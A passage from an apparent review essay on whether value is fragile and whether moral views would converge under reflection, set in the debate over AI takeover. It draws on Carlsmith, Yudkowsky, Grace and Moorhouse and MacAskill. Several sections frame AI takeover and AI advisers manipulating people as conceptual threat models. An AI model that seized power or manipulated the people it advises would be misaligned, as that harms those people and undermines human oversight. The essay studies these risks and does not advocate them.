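| 909 | 9 | 18 | 50% |
| 9,009 | 9 | 99 | 9.1% |
| 1,000,009 | 9 | 10,009 | 0.09% |

Ruth's and Owen's values don't change from row to row, but Ruth eventually runs out of shared goods to buy. She puts everything else into bliss, an *unsaturated* good (one she always wants more of) that Owen doesn't value. It matters both that Owen doesn't value bliss and that it is unsaturated. If he valued it at half the rate Ruth does, her plan would give him 5,009, or about half his maximum. If neither of them wanted more than a hundred units of their private good, Owen's maximum would be 10. He would get 90% of that even if Ruth ignored him, and she would have 999,900 units left over that she had no use for.

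*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) gives an example of how scarcity can put people in conflict even when their goals seem compatible. Suppose one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. Everything could be a red cube, but the two are probably at odds if both projects need energy and there isn't enough of it.

Owen's complaint in the bottom row is a peculiar one, though. He gets 9 in every row, so Ruth's power hasn't made him any worse off than before. He has only missed out on what he might have had. The model therefore supports the claim that a future run on someone else's values would fall far below its potential. It doesn't support the claim that such a future would be worth about nothing compared with the world today. For that, Ruth would also have to stop providing the shared goods, perhaps because her bliss machines needed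 the space. (How much a shortfall matters also depends on whether the right moral view is "fussy" or "easygoing", which the section on the worth of the future discusses.)

It is hard to say which model better describes people. Many of their desires, such as for a stamp collection, are quickly satisfied. But one insatiable value is enough to cause the problem, because it will eventually take up nearly all the spending. Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, makes this point about AIs, but adds that the existence of even one resource-hungry value is a substantial assumption that needs defending.

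Some pairs of agents with different values would each be content with the future the other would create, while in other pairs only one would be. An agent that wants at least one paperclip to exist would be content in a universe designed by a paperclip maximiser, but the maximiser would hate a universe with only one paperclip. People who care mainly about preventing suffering would be fine with most extreme futures, including a universe full of paperclips, staples or bare rock. They would object only to futures that contain a lot of suffering.

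### Are other people paperclip maximisers?

*An even deeper atheism* applies the argument from fragility to people. An atheist doesn't trust God to make the future good. Yudkowsky doesn't trust an AI to do it either, but he has some trust in human hearts, which a deeper atheist would not have.

Carlsmith starts by noting that extremal Goodhart applies to any two sets of values that differ slightly, whether they belong to machines or people. Humans have similar bodies, genes, brains and upbringings, but nobody had shown that these similarities are enough to make them an exception.

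Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept a universe that repeated the best experience forever, or one in which everybody lived in an experience machine. Yudkowsky thinks such futures would have lost almost everything of value. If the friends still held these views after reflection, they would be paperclip maximisers from his point of view. Classical utilitarians, who want a universe full of bliss, are at least as far from negative utilitarians, who want an empty one. Even two hedonists may be this far apart if they define happiness slightly differently. If value falls off rapidly as the definition changes, a universe filled with one hedonist's version of happiness is almost worthless to the other.

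Ordinary selfishness adds to the problem. Many people mainly want pleasure, status and a good life for themselves, their families and their communities. Two complete egoists could agree about everything that makes a life go well and still be opponents, because each wants that life only for themselves.

Reflection might remove these differences, as the next section discusses. Carlsmith notes that Yudkowsky has given a reason to doubt this for AI. An agent that reasons badly about facts will keep running into evidence that it is wrong, but on an anti-realist view nothing corrects its values in the same way. An AI that tidied up its messy goals could therefore end up with almost any values. People also have messy motives, and they too tidy them up from different starting points.

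Someone who accepted all of this would trust nobody else with great power. They couldn't trust their future selves either, because a person's values may shift slightly when they read a book, fall in love or feel ill. The only safe ruler of the universe would be that person with exactly their current values, which they might not keep for long.

Carlsmith explores this view to see where certain assumptions lead, but does not endorse it. In *Value fragility and AI takeover*, he tries to picture the futures that various people would consider ideal after reflection, and wouldn't be surprised if most of them were pretty great. This is a guess about a question he admits is hazy, and it doesn't refute the view.

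Anyone who accepts the argument for AIs but not for people has to say what the relevant difference is. One reasonable answer, which Carlsmith acknowledges in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, is that AIs are psychologically much less like humans than humans are like each other. But then the danger depends on how large the difference is, and the argument was supposed to show that even slightly different values are bad enough.

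The economist Robin Hanson (2025) makes a similar objection in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published that year. In Hanson's paraphrase, they argue that even if you know how evolution or training shaped a mind, you can predict little about what it will want in new conditions. It would have been very hard to predict that evolution would produce creatures who like ice cream, or sex with contraception. Hanson objects that this argument makes any change in values look fatal. Human values have changed a great deal over the centuries, and few people think this destroyed all value.

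Yudkowsky's position has moved somewhat. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he explains that the book doesn't rely heavily on the old fragility thesis, because he expects AI goals produced with present technology to be far from human values. That may be a good reason to worry about AI, but it has no bearing on whether people should worry about each other, since their values are much closer.

### Faces without noses

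Each of the three minds in *Value is Fragile* lacks a whole value, and Grace thinks this is the wrong kind of error to worry about. By the same reasoning, human faces are fragile, because a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. A child drawing from memory might leave out the nose, but AI systems trained on photographs to produce faces almost never do. Similarly, a person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, but a system that learned those values from many examples would probably make smaller mistakes.

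The point also applies to people, since they learn many of their values from examples. Grace regards human values as a region rather than a point. Different people end up in different parts of it, and the same person could too, depending on accidents in how they reflected. Grace can't describe a difference that would be small enough to survive a lot of training on human values and still be a disaster. Would it be a moral catastrophe, for instance, if future rulers cared slightly more about satisfaction, relative to joy, than they should?

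A small calculation supports Grace here. Suppose Ruth gives joy 51% of the weight and satisfaction 49%, and Owen does the reverse. Both want as much of each as possible, and a unit of resources buys the same amount of either. Ruth would spend everything on joy, however large her budget, because she values it slightly more, while Owen would spend everything on satisfaction. But Owen gets 0.49 from each unit Ruth spends, compared with 0.51 if he spent it himself, so he still gets 96% of his maximum. Differences in weight can produce very different worlds and still do little harm, as long as each person values what the other maximises.

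This is encouraging, because the surveys suggest that most people differ in how they weigh values rather than in which values they hold. But Grace's argument is less reassuring about disagreements in which some people give no weight at all to things that others prize. For example, philosophers who think only experiences make a life go well see no final value in knowledge or achievement.

It also has a weakness concerning optimisation, because a system that produces typical faces isn't searching for the most face-like face possible. Carlsmith compares recognising photographs of cats with creating the most catlike image possible. Image classifiers are reliable enough at the first task for everyday use, although *adversarial examples*, pictures that wouldn't mislead a person, can fool them. The second task is much harder with a faulty idea of a cat, because a search for the highest score will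 find images that score well because of those faults.

How well AI would do at the second task depends on the test. If you ask a current model for the most catlike image, you get something reasonable. Carlsmith leans towards a tougher test, in which a program searches for the image that a network scores as most likely to be a cat. Asking a model may not produce the image it would score highest, just as people can't necessarily tell you what would taste best to them.

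The same distinction applies to the ways people use their values. An honest person normally treats honesty as a filter. They rule out lies and then choose among the remaining options for other reasons, rather than looking for the most honest action possible. If Bob and Sally have slightly different ideas of honesty, they will still agree about almost every real case, and if Sally can be relied on not to cheat, Bob probably can too. Small differences are much more dangerous between people who each want to create as much of something as possible.

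So it matters how hard powerful people would optimise. When two agents' values are very different, even mild optimisation leads to very different outcomes. A human society and a paperclip maximiser would each make little that the other values, even if both had modest ambitions. When values are as close as Ruth's and Owen's, the difference shows only if somebody pushes towards an extreme. People may not want to go that far, but Carlsmith points out that a world less optimised by your own standards is worse by those standards, so it isn't obvious why anyone would stop. They might stop if they were unsure of their values, or if, like Alexander, they found every extreme repugnant.

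### The test of population growth

In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Matthew Barnett argued that if other people's values are so alien to yours that you should dread their having power, then population growth is bad for you, because each birth adds another such person and shrinks your share of the world's power. But he doubts that anyone would be better off if the Earth had 800 million people instead of 8 billion, and concludes that an argument with this implication needs revising.

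Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, answered that population growth takes place on the shared part of the track, in the normal world where people's concerns overlap and hardly anybody wants to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. Most people also care about each other for their own sake. Byrnes thinks that roughly 1% don't, that they already do a lot of damage, and that a world where 90% were like them would be dreadful. We can't infer from any of this how Bob would feel if Alice became dictator of the universe and filled the galaxies with whatever she liked best.

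Barnett replied that people's values often diverge in ordinary cases too, and that most economic and political behaviour is self-interested. A completely selfish baker would still sell you bread and have good reasons to obey the law. On this view, you can do well among people who don't share your values, as long as they gain from dealing with you.

The model of shared and private goods helps show where Barnett and Byrnes differ. While people are still short of the shared goods, more people produce more of them, and everyone can gain even if their private goods conflict. Barnett's case for population growth applies to this situation: more people make the world richer and speed up technology, which might extend Barnett's own life. Those are large gains for someone who is mortal and not very rich. But once Owen has everything he needs for a long and comfortable life, more wealth for Ruth does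 nothing for him. The only remaining question is then who gets the galaxies, and population growth up to now is no evidence about that.

### Wanting other people to get what they want

In the model, Ruth doesn't care what Owen wants, but most people aren't so indifferent to their friends. Carlsmith thinks a little "niceness" could fairly easily prevent the problem. If Ruth also values Owen getting what he wants, whatever that is, her ideal world will include some of it. She doesn't have to share his theory of the good life, or even see its appeal.

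But niceness has to compete with everything else a person wants. Suppose that Ruth, for Owen's sake, values each unit of his private good half as much as a unit of her own. She will still spend the whole million on bliss, because by her standards it does twice as much good there. Her kindness would make a difference if she treated it like one of the nine shared goods, as something to provide for early, and if Owen needed little to be satisfied. If he only wants his own corner of the universe to be as he likes it, she can give him that and give up very little. If he wants as much satisfied desire as possible, a single galaxy out of 20 billion would still leave him with almost nothing by his own standards.

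Ruth would also have to give Owen what he actually wants. She might be tempted to improve the gift by adding some bliss, and so spoil it for him.

Many people believe that others have a right to a fair share, so they don't weigh generosity against their own projects. Respect for that right works as a filter, like honesty. If Ruth and Owen each controlled half of the remaining million units, Owen would end up with 5,009, about half of his maximum, even if Ruth thought his plans were a complete waste.

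### From values to the balance of power

Carlsmith comes to see rules about who controls what as central to the problem. The thought experiments are frightening partly because each of them makes one agent the dictator of the universe. People have never all shared one set of values, and they haven't needed to, because checks and balances and many other limits and incentives have kept them from having to find out what their neighbours would do with absolute power. If you wouldn't trust any human with that much power, your refusal to trust an AI with it may have less to do with the AI's values than it first seemed.

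On this view, the urgent question is how to stop anyone from gaining so much power. Carlsmith doesn't find that very comforting, because advanced AI might upset the existing balance of power. Believing that value is fragile could also make a struggle for control more likely. If Ruth's ideal world is nearly worthless to Owen, and his to her, each has a strong reason to seize control before the other does. Carlsmith makes this point about humans and AIs, and suggests that credible promises to share power could help, since someone who can count on a decent outcome without fighting has less to gain from a fight.

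Preventing a dictatorship isn't enough to make the future good. Paperclip, staple and thumbtack maximisers could peacefully divide the universe among themselves, and it would still contain almost nothing you want. Carlsmith reports that many people expect a world with many powers to be much better, even for those who have no power, but he hasn't found a strong argument for this.

In reply, one reader, Cotton-Barratt, suggested that when many parties have to live together, each has reason to reward the others for being considerate and penalise them when they aren't, which favours values that are good for everyone. A single ruler with slightly wrong values has nobody to correct them and may overlook something important that others would have noticed. Another reader, Barnett, pointed out that billions of people today don't share an entirely selfish person's aims and could easily take everything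 that person owns. They usually don't, because of laws, moral norms and respect for other people.

These are good reasons to expect people with modest wants to do tolerably well in a world of many powers. Barnett's selfish person needs only a tiny fraction of the world's resources. Carlsmith concludes that goodness needs enough power to protect itself, but doesn't need to rule. That much power might be enough for a stamp collector. But Owen, who wants the universe to contain as much satisfied desire as possible, would still lose most of what he wants, even if everyone divided the galaxies fairly. The protection for people with modest wants may also weaken if the strong no longer gain anything from the weak and have no other reason to respect them.

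## Whether reflection would bring moral views together

Ruth and Owen would have no reason to fight if they came to want the same things done with the galaxies. Many people expect that, with enough information and a very long time to think, they would. When Moorhouse and MacAskill showed readers early drafts of *Convergence and Compromise*, a surprising number thought that even a global dictator could have a good chance of creating a nearly ideal world, because under the right conditions the dictator would work out what was valuable and come to care about it. If those readers are right, premise 3 is false, and it hardly matters who owns the galaxies.

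### Five questions about convergence

Predictions of moral convergence differ about who would converge, on what, under what conditions, and how closely. They also differ about whether the shared view would be correct.

Moral views might converge among all possible thinking beings, among all humans, or only among those with power. Agreement among eight billion people would help little if the few people who controlled the galaxies' resources disagreed.

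People whose moral views converge might come to share a belief, a preference or a motivation. Two people can both believe that they ought to give away half their income and still give nothing. Shared preferences can also lead to conflict, as David Sobel points out in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (1999). Two people who each want the larger slice of cake want the same kind of thing, but they will quarrel over it. They would agree about how the world should be if both wanted the same person to have it.

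The conditions range from a little more schooling to complete knowledge and millions of years of thought. Convergence is more plausible under more demanding conditions, but people are less likely ever to meet them.

How close people's views are depends partly on how we describe what they agree about, and we can find convergence between any views if we describe them vaguely enough. Sobel contrasts two people who both want to listen to music with two who both want to hear the Rolling Stones album *Exile on Main Street* very loud. Perhaps every rational being wants to live a good life, but this agreement is too vague to settle anything.

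Finally, everyone might converge on a mistake. If a government killed everyone who disagreed with it, the survivors would all agree, but they could still be wrong.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's term *WAM-convergence* means convergence that is widespread, accurate and motivating. The table compares it with a much bolder claim from Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994).

| Question | WAM-convergence | Smith's claim in 1994 |
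|---|---|---|
| Who converges? | Most people with power | Every possible fully rational being |
| On what? | Beliefs about what makes the future good, and motivation to pursue it | Desires |
| Under what conditions? | Reasonably good ones, with no major obstacle to a great future | Full information, coherence and sound reasoning |
| How closely? | Closely enough to produce a mostly great future | Completely, apart from matters of taste |
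| On the right view? | Yes | Yes, because their agreement is what makes it right |

WAM-convergence requires people to want to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be, because only people with this motivation would change course as their moral views improved. Philosophers call this wanting the good *de dicto*. Suppose Alice works to relieve poverty and then learns that something else would do more good. She would switch if she wanted the good *de dicto*, but not if she only wanted to relieve poverty, which happens to be good.

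### If there are moral truths to find

If moral truths exist, people might come to agree by discovering them, as they do in mathematics. Derek Parfit hoped for something like this. In *Reasons and Persons*, he observed that a majority had openly disbelieved in God only very recently, so ethics without religion was still at an early stage. He thought nobody could yet predict whether it would reach such agreement.

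In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit more boldly predicted that nearly everyone would have similar beliefs about what matters if they knew the relevant facts, used the same concepts, understood the arguments and were free of distorting influences. This prediction was important to him because he thought that deep disagreement in such conditions would make it hard to believe that people can recognise moral truths at all.

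Parfit spends much of the book arguing that followers of Kant, social contract theorists and consequentialists can all accept the same principles. He compares them to people "climbing the same mountain on different sides". These principles are the ones that would make things go best if everyone accepted them, but Ruth and Owen disagree about what "best" means. They could both accept Parfit's theory of right and wrong and still want to fill their galaxies with different kinds of mind.

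The comparison with mathematics has a similar weakness. Mathematicians agree about what counts as a proof, and they can check one line by line. When they disagree about which axioms to start from, they can explore both systems without harming anyone. Moral philosophers disagree mostly about the starting points, and they have no agreed way to check them. *Should we expect moral convergence?*, the unsigned draft that discusses the base-rate argument, allows that people might reach the same moral views from any starting point if moral truth attracted them as strongly as mathematical truth does. The survey of philosophers shows no sign of such a strong attraction, at least within a human career.

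The draft favours a more specific reason for hope, which is that some experiences reveal their own goodness to anyone who has them. Someone in ecstasy doesn't need an argument that it is good. People who wanted to do the right thing, and who tried enough kinds of experience, would all conclude that the world should contain more of the best ones. Owen might come to agree with Ruth if he experienced a week of sufficiently intense bliss.

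The author also thinks this theory is almost certainly wrong. Even if it is right, people who don't explore widely could miss nearly all the possible value, for instance if some unusual state of matter supports experiences a hundred times better than any others. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that humans may be unable to have the best experiences, just as a bat can't find out what it is like to be human without ceasing to be a bat.

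Owen's conversion would also be hard to interpret. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), Carlsmith imagines machines so blissful that people who spend time in them regularly come to see that time as the highest good. They may have discovered something, or the machines may have trained their brains as any addictive pleasure does. Owen would end up agreeing with Ruth in either case, so their agreement wouldn't show which had happened.

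### Values that evolved

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, gives a reason to doubt that people started anywhere near the moral truth. Nearly everyone thinks that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that someone who has treated them well deserves something in return. Street argues that creatures with the opposite values, who saw a favour as a reason to do harm, would leave few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem to feel some inclination to help those who have groomed them or shared food with them. Street accepts that culture and reflection have shaped human values too, and presents the evolutionary story as speculation. But if it is roughly right, natural selection had a huge influence on the intuitions from which people begin to reflect.

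Street argues that realists can't explain this influence. They may deny any connection between what natural selection favoured and what is really good, but then it would be a remarkable coincidence if human values were mostly correct. Or they may hold that our ancestors had more children because they grasped moral truths. Street thinks this is bad science, since caring for your children helps spread your genes whether or not you really ought to care for them.

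Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, explain this type of argument with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. A person believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that somebody gave them a pill designed to make them believe it. The belief may still be true (one species is native to Australia), but the person no longer has any justification for it.

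*Darwinian Normative Skepticism* finds problems with the two most popular replies. The first is that evolution favoured certain moral dispositions because they were reliable. The second, more modest reply is that the dispositions evolution favoured are in fact reliable, whatever the reason it favoured them. Its obvious weakness is that we can only check the values evolution gave us by using some of those same values.

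Street's argument gives more reason to doubt that people's moral views are accurate than to doubt that they would agree. Humans share the history that makes their starting points untrustworthy, which also makes those starting points similar, so people could reflect their way to the same wrong conclusion. The unsigned draft illustrates this by comparing humans with bees, lobsters and tigers. Any of these species might have been the one to develop higher intelligence, and it would be lucky if the one that did started close enough to the truth.

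Debunking arguments could even help moral views converge. Dale and Saad mention philosophers who argue on evolutionary grounds against particular values, such as selfishness, the desire for retribution, or favouritism towards our own species. One such argument does not count against universal benevolence. If everybody discarded the values that evolution explains and kept the rest, they might agree on much.

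But they would first have to agree on what to discard. *The Human-AI Reflective Equilibrium* imagines someone wondering whether to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others. They dismiss their reluctance as a relic of life in small bands, where attacking a neighbour was dangerous. Then they notice that their urge to save as many people as possible could also be a relic, from a time when people helped others to get help in return, so they have no intuition left to trust.

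### Believing without caring

Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that the moral truth would strike people as very weird. People who discovered it would still need a motive to act on it despite its weirdness.

*Internalists* about moral motivation think that a moral belief necessarily brings some motivation with it. On this view, someone who feels no reluctance to steal doesn't really believe that stealing is wrong. *Externalists* think that people can sincerely hold a moral belief and be completely unmoved by it.

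If internalism is true, people who came to share moral beliefs would also come to share some motivation. But they would also have a reason not to acquire beliefs that would cost them money. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that this may be why people dislike lectures about their duty to give to charity. If externalism is true, people don't need to avoid these lectures, because they can accept that they have a duty to give without being motivated to do so.

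American slaveholders varied in how far they acted on their moral beliefs. Thomas Jefferson condemned slavery in writing but freed only a handful of the more than 600 people he enslaved during his life. Robert Carter III, another Virginian, arranged in 1791 to free more than 450, at great cost to himself, after years of religious reflection. So realism doesn't guarantee that people would act on the moral truth, but it would be too pessimistic to assume that they wouldn't. Ignoring an unwelcome truth also takes some effort, especially when other people know it.

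### If value depends on what people would want

If there are no independent moral truths, idealisation is the most promising source of agreement. Carlsmith defines *idealising subjectivism* as the view that something is valuable for you if, and because, you would value it after some idealisation. In one of his examples, Alfred wants his puppy Doggo to be happy, but Doggo is an unfeeling robot. If Alfred knew this, he would stop caring. On this view, people can therefore be wrong about what is valuable, even if there are no moral truths beyond their own attitudes.

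In *The Moral Problem*, Smith argued that people have reasons to act only if all fully rational beings would converge in what they want. Otherwise, each person's reasons would depend on what they happened to want to begin with, which he thought too arbitrary to justify anything. He was optimistic that they would converge, because moral argument tends to produce agreement and had helped resolve past disputes that seemed as hard to settle as today's.

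David Lewis had been more cautious in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989). He proposed that values are what we would be disposed to value if we could imagine them fully. But even then, different people might be disposed to value different things, so what counts as a value would depend on who "we" are. Lewis would have preferred to avoid this result, but he left open whether anyone could.

Sobel rejects both of Smith's claims, though he grants that Smith handles tastes well. If you like wine and Smith likes beer, you can agree that someone who likes wine has a reason to go to a wine bar. But people treat some preferences as *ideals*. Sobel borrows an example from Allan Gibbard, who dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he comes to like it. Gibbard also opposes cruelty, and he wants not to be cruel even if he comes to want to be. For Smith's kind of convergence, everyone would have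 to agree about which preferences are tastes and share all their ideals. Ruth treats bliss as an ideal. If she treated it as a taste, she would be happy for Owen to fill his galaxy with whatever he liked.

Sobel also doubts that reasons depend on universal agreement. If they did, and people's views failed to converge, nobody would have any reason to avoid pain. Historically, people have often agreed because of faulty logic, a persuasive speaker, a shared upbringing or religious authority, and some who disagreed were unable to object. To use history as evidence, Smith would need a series of cases in which radically different cultures came to agree because of facts and good reasoning.

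Smith now accepts that he failed to show that rational beings would converge. He imagines two excellent philosophers called Shinger and Shcanlon, based on the utilitarian Peter Singer and the contractualist T. M. Scanlon. Each carefully considers the other's premises and finds satisfactory grounds for rejecting them. To show that one of them is reasoning badly, Smith would have to explain whose premises deserve belief, and he can't do this without assuming the moral conclusions he is trying to establish. He had earlier suggested that people who start from bad premises are guilty of groupthink or intellectual arrogance, but he couldn't define these faults without making the same assumption.

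Smith has a new argument for a more limited convergence. He proposes that an ideal agent reliably does what they have most reason to do, whatever the circumstances. Other people, or the agent's own later self, can get in the way. Ideal agents are therefore more reliable if they all want everyone to be able to learn about the world and pursue their aims, and also want not to interfere with anyone doing so. Smith concludes that all possible ideal agents have both desires.

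Smith defers the argument that this is the best account of an ideal agent, and a tyrant may wonder why being an ideal agent matters. Even if Smith is right, his argument only gives Ruth a reason to leave Owen alone, and neither of them has a reason to change their plans for a galaxy.

### What the eccentrics prove

Smith originally claimed that all possible rational beings would converge, so a single possible exception would refute his claim. Street's ideally coherent eccentrics, such as the perfectly consistent Caligula, seem to be exceptions. Carlsmith thinks idealising subjectivists clearly have to accept some such cases.

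WAM-convergence could still happen even if we can imagine Caligulas who would never come to share other people's moral views, because it concerns most of the people who will actually have power. Similarly, schoolchildren can agree about sums even if there could be a mind that was incapable of learning arithmetic.

If Caligula can know all the facts and be perfectly consistent, then facts and consistency alone don't lead to any particular values. Agreement among real people would have to depend on something else, such as the similarity of human minds, or moral truths that Caligula can't see.

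### The dilemma about idealisation

Moorhouse and MacAskill, like the unsigned draft, argue that subjectivists can't count on a better method of idealisation to bring moral views together where facts and consistency fail. If there is one correct way to idealise people, whatever they think of it, then there is an objective standard for forming values, and subjectivists adopted their view because they doubted that such standards exist. But if each person's own preferences determine the method, people will choose different methods and probably get different results. For instance, some people want to remove every inconsistency from their values, and others don't mind a few.

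Carlsmith explains why a neutral method is hard to find. Full information is his most promising candidate, because someone who knows everything has nothing more to learn from the world. But no human brain could hold it all, so he imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants to build vast numbers of tiny mirrored machines that bounce light in complicated patterns. He can't explain why, except to say that it is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. Carlsmith would rather make a world of happy puppies. Galaxy Joe calls this a ridiculous mistake, and Carlsmith can't tell whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or just become alien.

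The order in which people learn things may matter too. If a certain novel tends to turn its readers into egoists, someone who reads it early may respond differently to every book they read afterwards. Two versions of the same person could read the same books in different orders and end up with different values.

Letting people choose their own method doesn't solve the problem, because they may be undecided about that too. Asking their idealised selves to choose is circular, like using the best voting system to decide which voting system is best. Those selves' approval is also too easy a test for a method to pass, since someone brainwashed into loving paperclips would approve of the brainwashing.

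One person may therefore have many possible idealised selves who disagree with each other. If so, it is unclear what it would mean for Ruth's idealised values to match Owen's. Carlsmith answers that people must partly create their values by choosing. When a friend was distressed that his idealised self might be like Voldemort, Carlsmith replied that the friend could refuse to follow that self.

The dilemma shows that nothing in subjectivism guarantees convergence, but different methods of idealising could still happen to produce the same views. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible selves would devote themselves to eating bricks or maximising helium. One reader of his essay recommends idealising in small steps, with the person at each step approving the next. This might deal with the most obvious mistakes, but the reader expects to face the hard questions about which idealisations are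 best again later.

### Free parameters

Suppose Owen gives in, and he and Ruth both become classical utilitarians. Like the followers of the two kinds of hedonium, they could still disagree about what to do with a galaxy, because the theory leaves some questions open, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call *free parameters*. One is what happiness is. It could be a pleasant feeling, for example, or liking whatever you feel. Others are which experiences are best, including kinds nobody has ever had, and which brains or computers produce them most efficiently.

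Experiments could settle some of these questions, such as how much energy a brain needs. But if there are no moral truths, no experiment can show how much one kind of experience is worth compared with another. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare relying on shared human preferences here to expecting two people to pick the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

Other moral views leave even more questions open. People who value beauty or knowledge as well as happiness have to agree on how to weigh these goods against each other, and on whether ten times as much of something is ten times as good. People can also differ in how they reflect, including how much weight they give to intuitions compared with simple theories, and how far they are willing to move from the views they began with.

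A few open questions can make complete agreement unlikely. If Ruth and Owen have a 90% chance of agreeing on each of 20 questions, independently of the others, their chance of agreeing on all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The real chance would probably be higher, because people who agree on one question are more likely to agree on the next.

Complete agreement may not be necessary, though. If Ruth and Owen each rate the other's favourite experience almost as highly as their own, they will lose little by disagreeing, as in the earlier example of joy and satisfaction. But if Ruth believes only living brains can feel anything, and Owen fills his galaxy with computers, she will think his galaxy is worthless. The argument from free parameters is therefore strongest for all-or-nothing disagreements like this one.

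### A random walk or a common pull

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to a walk in which two people set off from the same spot in slightly different directions. If their directions differ by one degree, they will be about 17 centimetres apart after ten metres and about 1.7 miles apart after a hundred miles. By this analogy, people may agree today only because they haven't reflected much. Technology could also make people less alike, if some stay human and others upload their minds to computers and redesign them.

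Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the walk is at least partly random. In a purely random walk, each step goes in a random direction, regardless of the earlier steps. The typical distance between two walkers (the root mean square) keeps growing as they walk. After *n* steps each, it is √(2*n*) steps, which is about 14 steps after 100 steps and about 1,414 after a million.

A weak pull towards a common point changes this completely. Suppose that before each random step, both walkers move 1% of the way towards some fixed point, which might be the moral truth. The typical distance between them then levels off at about ten steps, however long they walk, and where they started no longer matters. So a long period of reflection is dangerous if there is no common pull, but if there is even a weak one, it gives that pull time to work. (Whether ten steps is close enough depends on how much is lost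 by small differences.)

The main evidence that reflection pulls moral views together is that people who reflect tend to find the same arguments persuasive. When people change their moral views after careful thought, they can often give reasons that would have persuaded their former selves. They are also more likely to move towards the views of someone who has thought about the question for longer, which they don't do on matters of taste such as ice cream. These patterns would be strange if reflection changed views at random.

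Most of this evidence comes from people with similar cultures and educations, who also have social reasons to agree. And an argument can only persuade people who accept its premises. A society that cares only about making paperclips and one that cares only about making staples might both realise that theft hurts production and ban it, but no argument about theft would make either adopt the other's goal. Human reflection might likewise produce agreement about how to live together without changing what Ruth and Owen ultimately want. Philosophers' overall positions moved very little between 2009 and 2020, so any pull on the questions that divide them is probably weak. But a pull as weak as 1% per step would be hard to notice in eleven years.

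### More than one endpoint

Moral views could also be drawn towards several different endpoints. *Are there Multiple Moral Endpoints?* starts from the idea that reality rules out some views. If markets are the right solution to some problem, societies that try other solutions will eventually abandon those alternatives. The post's example is the Chinese government advising Cuba to adopt market reforms.

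Other views make sense only in certain combinations. The Confucian philosopher Xunzi held that human nature is bad and that people need the traditional rites to become better. Someone who thinks human nature is good has no need for the rites, a position the post calls Taoist for convenience. Both positions are coherent, but it would be odd to believe that people are bad and that nothing could make them better. If a superintelligent Confucian and a superintelligent Taoist could each examine themselves and the world and find no reason to change, reflection would have at least two endpoints.

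Moral reflection needn't have very many endpoints. Some differences between societies are trivial, like the colours of a flag, and societies that now disagree may eventually reach the same endpoint. The post's author speculates that American and Chinese society might both create AIs that develop towards one endpoint, while an AI created by Nazi society would have developed towards another. The author guesses that humanity is now close to the dividing line between endpoints, so becoming a little wiser could matter a great deal.

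One commenter doubted that moral change must reach an endpoint. On this view, moral progress is mostly adaptation to material circumstances. People could condemn slavery once they were rich enough to do without it, and they may soon condemn eating meat for the same reason. As their minds and circumstances keep changing, they will keep finding new things to want, unless somebody locks in their values. The author replied that an endpoint is a view about what to do once all the useful technology exists. The author added that there might be one best design for a transistor, but it would be strange if there were one obvious thing to fill the universe with.

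Moorhouse and MacAskill question the common view that, after reflection, humans would agree with each other but not with aliens or AIs. They find both almost no convergence and convergence that includes many aliens and AIs more plausible. They argue that if only a narrow range of futures is nearly ideal, human similarity isn't enough to lead everyone there. Some feature of the world, such as much stronger arguments for the right view, would have to lead people to it, and would probably lead other intelligent beings to it too. This argument depends on the range being narrow. If Ruth would be satisfied with a future run on values roughly like her own, a similar brain and upbringing might be enough to make Owen's values acceptable to her, while a paperclip maximiser's still would not be.

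### Advice from superintelligent AI

Humans may be bad at moral philosophy. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compared the most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, because they can barely do philosophy. A superintelligent AI could think of arguments that no human would and correct the mistakes about facts and logic that now make people disagree about morality.

It could also provide much better evidence about convergence. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that each person could run billions of simulations of their own reflection, each lasting millions of simulated years, with different starting points and methods. If Ruth's simulated selves reached many different views, she would learn that her reflection doesn't lead to any single view. If nearly all of hers and nearly all of Owen's reached the same view, both would have a strong reason to take it seriously.

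They might still not act on it. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to carry out policies rather than whether their values are mistaken. People could use AI in the same way, by asking how best to serve their religion, their country or themselves. Even an open-minded person may not be able to follow the argument. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of trying to explain the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

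People would also need to tell good advice from manipulation. Carlsmith considers a test by which a new belief is suspect if the adviser could have persuaded you of anything, whatever its content. But by this test your love of your home town is suspect too, since you would have come to love a different town if you had grown up there. And people might accept some ideas because of their content even though those ideas are wrong. The adviser's own values may also be unstable. Dale and Saad point out that an AI might change its values in response to evolutionary debunking arguments, whether or not those arguments are good.

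If everyone consulted the same AI, they might come to agree only because it was very persuasive. *The Human-AI Reflective Equilibrium* cautions against hoping for universal moral agreement, and favors a world of many different AIs that watch each other and cooperate. Such a world would also better test whether reflection brings moral views together. If AIs trained in different ways by different groups all led people to the same moral view, the agreement would be much harder to attribute to one persuasive AI.

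## What would shape values if nobody steered

Reflection can bring values together only if it influences what happens. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a future that humanity never chooses, where evolutionary forces explain events better than anyone's deliberation does. Even if nearly everyone held the same moral view, they could collectively fail to act on it. For example, the owners of every shipping company might want to pollute less but keep burning the cheapest fuel for fear of losing customers to competitors.

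Forces like this could still make values more alike. Whether that would be good depends on which values they push people towards. The main forces proposed in the literature on the long-term future are cultural drift and competition, the advantage savers have over spenders, growing wealth, and the training of AI systems.

### Drift and competition

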